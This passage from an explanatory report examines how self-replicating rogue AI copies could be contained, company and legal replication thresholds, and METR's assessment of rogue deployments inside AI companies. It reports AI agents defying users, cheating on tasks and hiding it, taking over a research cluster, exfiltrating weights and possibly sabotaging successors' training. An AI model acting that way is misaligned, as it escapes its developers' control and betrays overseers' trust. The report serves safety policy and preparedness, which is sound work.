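| Nuclear explosions high above the Earth | Electromagnetic pulses might destroy electronics and cut off power | Widespread loss of power and communications, and possibly nuclear war | Probably not viable |
| Shutting down the internet | Copies would find it harder to spread and coordinate, but would keep running | Severe disruption to finance, public safety and other essential services | Very difficult, and unlikely to be complete |
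| Releasing AI tools against it | The tools would delete copies or use up the compute they need | Less damage to infrastructure, but people might lose control of the tools | More promising than the others, but speculative |

A nuclear electromagnetic pulse would damage electronics only where it was strong enough, and ordinary buildings weaken it. A metal-sided building without windows cuts the field strength tenfold. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States with a strong pulse would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate. People would also lose equipment they needed to fight the AI, while some of the AI's hardware might survive inside shielded buildings.

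No one can turn the internet off from a single place. The US government could try to make the largest network operators stop directing traffic, but many of them are outside the United States. It could also shut down the root servers of the domain name system, most of whose operators are American. Most look-ups of website names would then fail after about a day, but an AI could use numerical addresses instead. Disconnecting the busiest exchange points and undersea cables could disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private cables would still carry some. All of these measures would leave existing copies of the AI running, and people would have to hunt for them without the internet.

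Vermeer describes two kinds of AI tool that could be used against a rogue AI. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto as many computers as possible and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needed. But they would also be self-replicating programs, deliberately released, so they could create the problem they were meant to solve. A "hunter/killer" AI would find and delete copies of the rogue AI. Its operators could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal its compute. But to win, the hunter/killer might need as much independence as the rogue AI, and safeguards that kept it under control might also make it too weak.

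These verdicts apply to an extreme case, in which the AI is spread across the world, threatens an imminent catastrophe and can operate without human maintainers. Vermeer left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, and thinks they would probably be better whenever people can identify specific targets. The analysis gives little reason to think a smaller outbreak would be unstoppable, but it suggests that governments should not count on an emergency measure to stop a large one.

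### Planning, and who could act

Governments and companies had made few preparations for AI loss of control incidents when RAND reviewed them in July 2025. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear threshold at which such an incident should trigger an emergency response, and no agreement on the warning signs. They recommended that developers write procedures for raising the alarm and practise them regularly, and that governments consider mandatory incident reporting and protect employees who report problems. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) combines emergency response with testing and monitoring, in a plan meant to keep society prepared indefinitely.

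Gruetzemacher (2026) argues in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that the right response depends on whether the system is working against people. If agents are merely reacting to one another too quickly, an automatic circuit breaker can disconnect them until someone finds the fault. The breaker should also disconnect them if it fails. If the agents are resisting control, people should take progressively stronger measures and keep each one in place until they confirm that the threat is gone.

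Gruetzemacher separates containment, which stops copies from operating freely, from neutralisation, which removes the threat. If people restore the network while copies remain, the outbreak can begin again, as it did in Guan and colleagues' laboratory after they missed one copy. An agent that planned ahead could leave dormant copies to restart once the network was restored. Permanently replacing the affected equipment would be the most reliable remedy, but Gruetzemacher doubts that anyone would pay for it unless the damage was already enormous.

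No single authority could order all of these measures. A developer can stop a model on its own servers, and a cloud provider can close a customer's account. The owner of a hijacked machine can disconnect it, but only after someone tells them about the problem. Internet providers can filter traffic, and in the network that Moore and colleagues modelled, the ten largest could block almost 90 percent of the routes between infected and vulnerable machines. Blocking nearly all of the routes would take dozens of providers. The Conficker group had no official sponsor and relied on persuasion.

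National governments would have to decide on anything more drastic. Gruetzemacher thinks a widespread shutdown of power or other critical infrastructure should require approval at the highest political level, because it could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. Preparing for these losses could make a shutdown less deadly and leaders more willing to order one in time. Each government can give orders only on its own territory, so shutting down copies in several countries would require prior agreements or violating another country's sovereignty.

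RAND rehearsed such a decision in *Infinite Potential*, an exercise in which participants played the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. They first had to respond to a worldwide cyberattack. About a week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were behind it and were spreading through the world's computers. The participants particularly needed to know who or what had caused the attack, because this affected how other countries would respond. A government that blamed a foreign rival by mistake might start a conflict and lose the cooperation it needed to remove the agents.

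### Is there an off switch?

Guan and colleagues write that defenders could not stop their worm by taking any single point of control offline. Jeffrey Ladish relies on the same idea when he warns that nobody could shut down a rogue AI. METR was also pessimistic about finding all the groups of machines in a hidden population.

Every copy depends on physical things that people control. Gruetzemacher argues that an AI system would need data centres, networks, power, factories and robots to operate on a global scale. But people need most of these things too. Switching off the world's electricity would stop the copies but could also kill a great many people, so it could not be an ordinary way to shut them down.

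Copies would be much easier to shut down if they needed equipment that most people don't. The largest open-weight models run on specialised chips, mostly in professionally managed data centres, whose operators can shut down individual machines without disrupting essential services such as water. But if a useful small model could spread across household devices, as Zhou and Freeman fear, defenders would have to deal with millions of owners, as they did with the Conficker worm. Whether distributed copies can be shut down therefore depends on how small a capable model can become.

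People don't need an off switch if they can remove copies faster than new ones appear, but a small advantage may not be enough. Suppose there are 10,000 copies of an agent that would double in number every three days if nobody removed any. If people remove copies at a continuous rate of 25 percent a day, just above the rate at which new ones appear, it takes about 16 months to get down to one copy. At 50 percent a day, it takes about five weeks. At the slower rate, the population would also start growing again if the agents switched to a better model and their doubling time fell to two and a half days.

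Society already tolerates a background level of computer viruses, and it could probably tolerate some AI copies that send spam or commit minor fraud. Conficker stayed on many machines for years without giving its author control of them. But keeping the number of copies low is not enough if a single copy could cause a catastrophe. People would then have to find every copy or protect whatever it might attack.

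## Should self-replication be a line that triggers action?

Preventing a population of copies is much easier than stopping one, so AI companies have looked for a warning sign for when to act. Several initially chose self-replication. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) gives autonomous replication as an example of the thresholds METR found when it first compared company policies in August 2024.

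Self-replication was chosen partly because researchers could test for it, since a task such as installing a model on a new server has a clear pass or fail. It also seemed to mark the point at which a system becomes hard to shut down. In its first *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind (2024) reasoned that a model able to obtain resources and run more copies of itself could expand its activities without running short of compute, and that it might be especially difficult to constrain if well-equipped criminals supported it.

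### The Beijing red line

Scientists from China and the West proposed a stricter rule at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* states that AI systems should never be able to copy or improve themselves unless people explicitly approve it and help. The rule covers both exact copies and new AI systems of similar or greater ability. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*.

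The statement is not binding, though the scientists presented it to senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. It is also ambiguous because it concerns what a system is able to do. The agents in Palisade's 2026 test copied themselves without human help, but only after a person told them to. A model that can copy itself when asked could presumably also do so without being asked, so on a literal reading those agents had already crossed the line.

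The World Economic Forum (2025) instead describes a red line for behaviour, under which an AI system must not replicate itself without authorisation. An agent that copies itself in an approved experiment doesn't cross that line. This version is easier to comply with, but it gives less warning, because people learn that a system has crossed the line only after an unauthorised copy exists.

### Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

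Anthropic made replication a binding threshold in its voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The first version, which took effect in September 2023, defined AI safety levels with stricter precautions for more capable models. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or achieved a 50 percent success rate on a set of replication tasks. The second condition applied even if the model needed extra training to pass, as long as that training cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training.

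Anthropic (2023) committed to pausing training if a model was about to reach a level for which the company had not yet prepared the security measures. At level 3, those measures had to make it unlikely that anyone except a government could steal the weights. Better security is a sensible response to this danger, because a closed model also needs its weights file to replicate.

The 50 percent threshold was meant to give early warning. A model with a 50 percent chance of passing each of the five steps of replication would have only about a 3 percent chance of completing the whole cycle (0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03). Anthropic also noted that the tasks measured what a model could do if nobody tried to stop it, which made passing them much less dangerous than it sounds.

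In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the threshold with a "checkpoint". If a model could do software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, Anthropic would test it further but would not automatically apply the stricter precautions. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, an online discussion, includes a complaint that Anthropic gave no reason for the change. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* objects that the new policy ignored the risk of a model exfiltrating itself, apart from a parenthetical note that autonomous replication might need attention.

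Anthropic did explain a related decision, to replace its original autonomy tasks. In its record of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) described those tasks as placeholders. It had already switched to tasks that it considered a stronger test, and it admitted that it should perhaps have updated the policy first.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from July, has four main thresholds, and none mentions replication. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. The third concerns the automation of research, and one way to reach it is for AI to double the pace of AI progress. METR's rough estimate in October suggests that Anthropic may be near that point. The fourth concerns AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could make a later catastrophe much more likely through sabotage. Anthropic expects this risk to matter first inside AI companies,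 where a model could interfere with the training of its successors.

The consequences of crossing a threshold have also become weaker. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it can't commit to following those recommendations on its own. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace.

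OpenAI's first framework, published in beta in December 2023, included replication under "model autonomy". A model that could survive and replicate in the outside world with minimal human direction would have been rated "critical", and OpenAI would not have developed it further unless safeguards reduced the risk.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version, split model autonomy into three parts. Self-improvement became a Tracked Category, which means that OpenAI tests for it before releasing a model and requires safeguards above set levels. Autonomous replication and adaptation became a Research Category, which OpenAI only promises to study. (The third part, working alone on long tasks, also became a Research Category.) To be tracked, a risk has to meet five criteria:

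1. There is a plausible route from the capability to severe harm.
2. Tests can measure the capability.
3. The harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
4. The harm would not be possible with older tools.
5. The harm is immediate or can't be put right.

OpenAI said it made the change because its analysis of how replication could cause such harm was "not yet sufficiently mature". Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported the change as the addition of a category for models that could self-replicate. The category's name was new, but OpenAI had moved replication from a group of risks that could halt development to a group that could not.

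Mowshowitz objects in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that a company can't protect itself by defending only against dangers it can describe in detail, especially when the danger is autonomous replication. This is a reasonable worry about the first criterion. METR had also published a fairly detailed description of this danger five months earlier, although METR gave it a lower priority than other threats.

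Google DeepMind's 2024 threshold was the most demanding of the three. A model would reach it if it could obtain resources on its own and use them to keep more copies of itself running on hardware it rented. If a model got close before the necessary precautions were ready, the company would pause development or release, or adopt extra measures such as more precise tests.

The threshold lasted less than nine months. Google explained in a footnote to the second version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) that a new section on misalignment now covered most of the serious risk. It thought that ordinary precautions, along with security at about the second of RAND's five levels for protecting model weights, would be enough to deal with criminals misusing an autonomous model. Google DeepMind's public announcement, *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), presented the new section as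 an advance and did not mention the threshold's removal.

That section was about whether a model could understand its situation and act stealthily enough to undermine human control. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, keeps this idea as a "Stealth and Situational Awareness" level. When a model reaches that level, Google regularly assesses the risk, including the risk from using it inside the company. Replication has no level of its own, though Google intends its security measures to stop a model from exfiltrating itself.

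These companies and scientists all had self-replication in mind but drew their lines in such different places that current systems have crossed some and not others.

| Line | What crosses it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Succeeding at half of a set of laboratory tasks, with nobody intervening | Probably crossed, since models did well on AISI's similar tasks in 2025 |
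| Beijing statement, 2024 | Being able to copy itself without human approval and help | Crossed in the laboratory, on a literal reading |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Acquiring resources and keeping copies running on rented hardware | Nobody has demonstrated this |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Replicating, resisting shutdown and committing crimes that add up to severe harm | Nobody has demonstrated this |

OpenAI's definition also leaves out any agent that relies on a capability OpenAI tracks in another category. An agent that spread by hacking, as Palisade's did, could therefore count as a cybersecurity risk but not a replication risk.

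### What the line misses

A threshold based only on copying would cover simple malware such as the Morris worm, which could do nothing it had not been programmed to do. A threshold can exclude such programs by also requiring the system to adapt to new conditions or obtain its own resources, as Google DeepMind's did, but this makes it harder to test.

A harmless model can also pass a copying test. Hintze's smallest self-replicating models had about 1.2 million weights and could do little except reproduce their own code. The Fudan researchers got a model with 14 billion weights to copy itself when much stronger models were in ordinary use. A company that had to take emergency measures whenever a model passed would do so for many models that posed little danger, and would probably start to treat the test as a formality.

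The more serious problem is that a dangerous model might never cross the line. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did not copy themselves, and a model could sabotage its successor's training from the servers where its developer had put it. Replication tests also measure skills that an agent inside an AI company hardly needs. In Palisade's test, most failures came from moving the weights and getting the copy to work. In a developer's data centre, the weights are already there, and employees' software routinely starts new copies.

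A self-replication test is a poor way to decide whether a model is dangerous overall, but unlike a test of sabotage skills, it gives some information about whether the model would survive outside its developer's control. Anthropic's 2024 checkpoint was a reasonable compromise in one respect, because a result that can mean so many things is a better reason for closer study than for an emergency response. But the checkpoint measured general software skill, and a model can be good at programming and still be unable to keep a copy of itself running.

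### Rogue deployments inside AI companies

Replication tests miss the danger of a rogue deployment, which METR defines as a group of agents running autonomously without people's knowledge. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it assess whether the AI agents they were using internally between 16 February and 16 March could start one.

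According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the researchers had access to the companies' most capable internal models and to unpublished information, such as how the companies used those models. They looked at what the models could do, whether the models might be inclined to act against their developers, and whether monitoring would catch them. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes one exercise in which a person had to imagine being an evil version of Claude and work out how to start a rogue deployment without getting caught.

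METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a "minimal" rogue deployment. This matters because the models were already at work inside the companies. But starting a small deployment is much easier than keeping it going while people search for it, and "plausibly" means that METR could not rule one out; it did not observe one. The role-playing exercise is better evidence about gaps in monitoring than about the models, since a person thought of the plan.

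The evidence on motive is the hardest to interpret. The report documents 44 incidents of agents defying their users, which is some evidence of motive. But an agent that cheats on a task and hides it may have no interest in running secretly for months.

OpenAI's slow response to the July attack supports METR's finding on opportunity, which was that monitoring had serious gaps. Some of OpenAI's agents took over a research cluster, but nobody has reported that they started another agent there, so the incident doesn't show that agents would use those gaps to set up a deployment of their own.

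METR's approach is also less practical as a warning line because it depends on companies' cooperation. Anyone with a suitable computer can run a replication test on an open-weight model, whereas METR needed four companies to give it access. METR reported that, apart from exceptions it noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. That was better than its October assessment of Anthropic, which withheld much of the key evidence from the public, but in both cases the companies had agreed to take part.

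### Open-weight models

A company that keeps its model weights secure has good reason to worry more about sabotage inside the company than about copies running outside it. This doesn't apply to open-weight models, because their copies are outside the developer's control from the start.

Google dropped its threshold because it thought moderately good security would be enough to deal with the misuse of autonomous models. But security can't protect weights that a company has published, and Google releases open-weight models, including the Gemma 4 model that Zhou and Freeman ran on a set of TV boxes. Google's 2026 framework lets the company openly release a model that has reached a threshold if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks. Since replication has no threshold, the framework doesn't specifically require Google to test for it before making that judgement.

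Many developers of open-weight models have no published framework. When METR updated its comparison in December 2025, it counted 12 companies with one. Alibaba and Z.ai, whose models did the copying in Palisade's test and in Zhou and Freeman's, were not among them. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, however, still rates models for self-replication.

The case for a replication threshold is strongest just before a developer publishes a model's weights, when it can still test further, release a weaker model or keep the weights private. The test would have to include ordinary defences and require the copies to stay running; otherwise it would block the release of harmless models. It would also have to allow for better harnesses that other people can add after release.

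A threshold at one company would achieve little if a competitor released an equally capable model the next month. Anthropic gave this collective problem as its reason for weakening its commitments, and the problem is one argument for putting such rules into law.

### What the law requires

Self-replication appears in European rules but is not a trigger in the two main American state laws.

| Rule | Does it name self-replication? | What it requires |
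|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, recital 110 | Yes | Nothing by itself |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Yes, as a possible source of loss of control | Companies that sign must assess loss of control and report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | No | Large developers must publish a safety framework, and developers must report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | From 1 January 2027, large developers must publish a framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |

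Recital 110 of the EU AI Act lists risks that powerful general-purpose models might pose to society, including that models could copy themselves or train other models. A recital explains a law's purpose and helps courts interpret it, but creates no duty. The Act's binding provisions require developers of models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce such risks and to report serious incidents, but they don't single out replication.

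The code of practice explains how developers can meet those duties. It is voluntary, but companies that sign it must assess four risks for every model it covers. One is loss of control, which means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The code lists self-replication as one way this could happen. It also gives developers five days to report a serious security breach, which expressly includes a model exfiltrating its own weights.

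California's law concerns catastrophic risks, which it defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. One way this could happen is if a model evades the control of its developer or user. The law also requires large developers to consider the risk that a model they use internally will get around their oversight, so it covers part of what METR studied.

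OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with the Californian and European rules, shows how a company can satisfy them without a replication threshold. It divides loss of control into three tiers, based on how autonomous and deceptive a model is. The top tier includes, for example, a model that can acquire resources and expand its capacity "against active countermeasures". This nearly describes a successful replicator, but OpenAI calls the tiers exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement.

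The laws also apply mainly to very large models. The EU presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and California's law starts at 10²⁶. Training takes roughly six calculations per weight for each token. If Alibaba trained its 27-billion-weight Qwen model on 36 trillion tokens, the same number it used for the small Qwen model in Hintze's experiment, the training took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations. That is a little over half the European threshold and about a seventeenth of the Californian one. Yet this model copied itself across four countries in Palisade's test. The European Commission can also designate smaller models as systemic risks, but developers would not automatically have to treat them that way.

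Suppose a larger model covered by both sets of rules copied its weights to a rented server, and its developer shut the copy down before it hurt anyone. A company that had signed the European code would have to report this within five days if the breach was serious. In California, the escape of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. The developer would still have to report the escape if the model had deceived the developer to get past its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. But a model that used a connection someone had left open might not meet that condition.

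If an AI system copies itself out of its developer's control without permission, both the model's training and the company's security have failed. That is clearer evidence of a problem than a test score of 50 percent, because researchers can argue about whether such a score means that a model is dangerous. Developers should have to report an escape like this even if the copy did no harm, since other companies may be running similar models behind similar defences.
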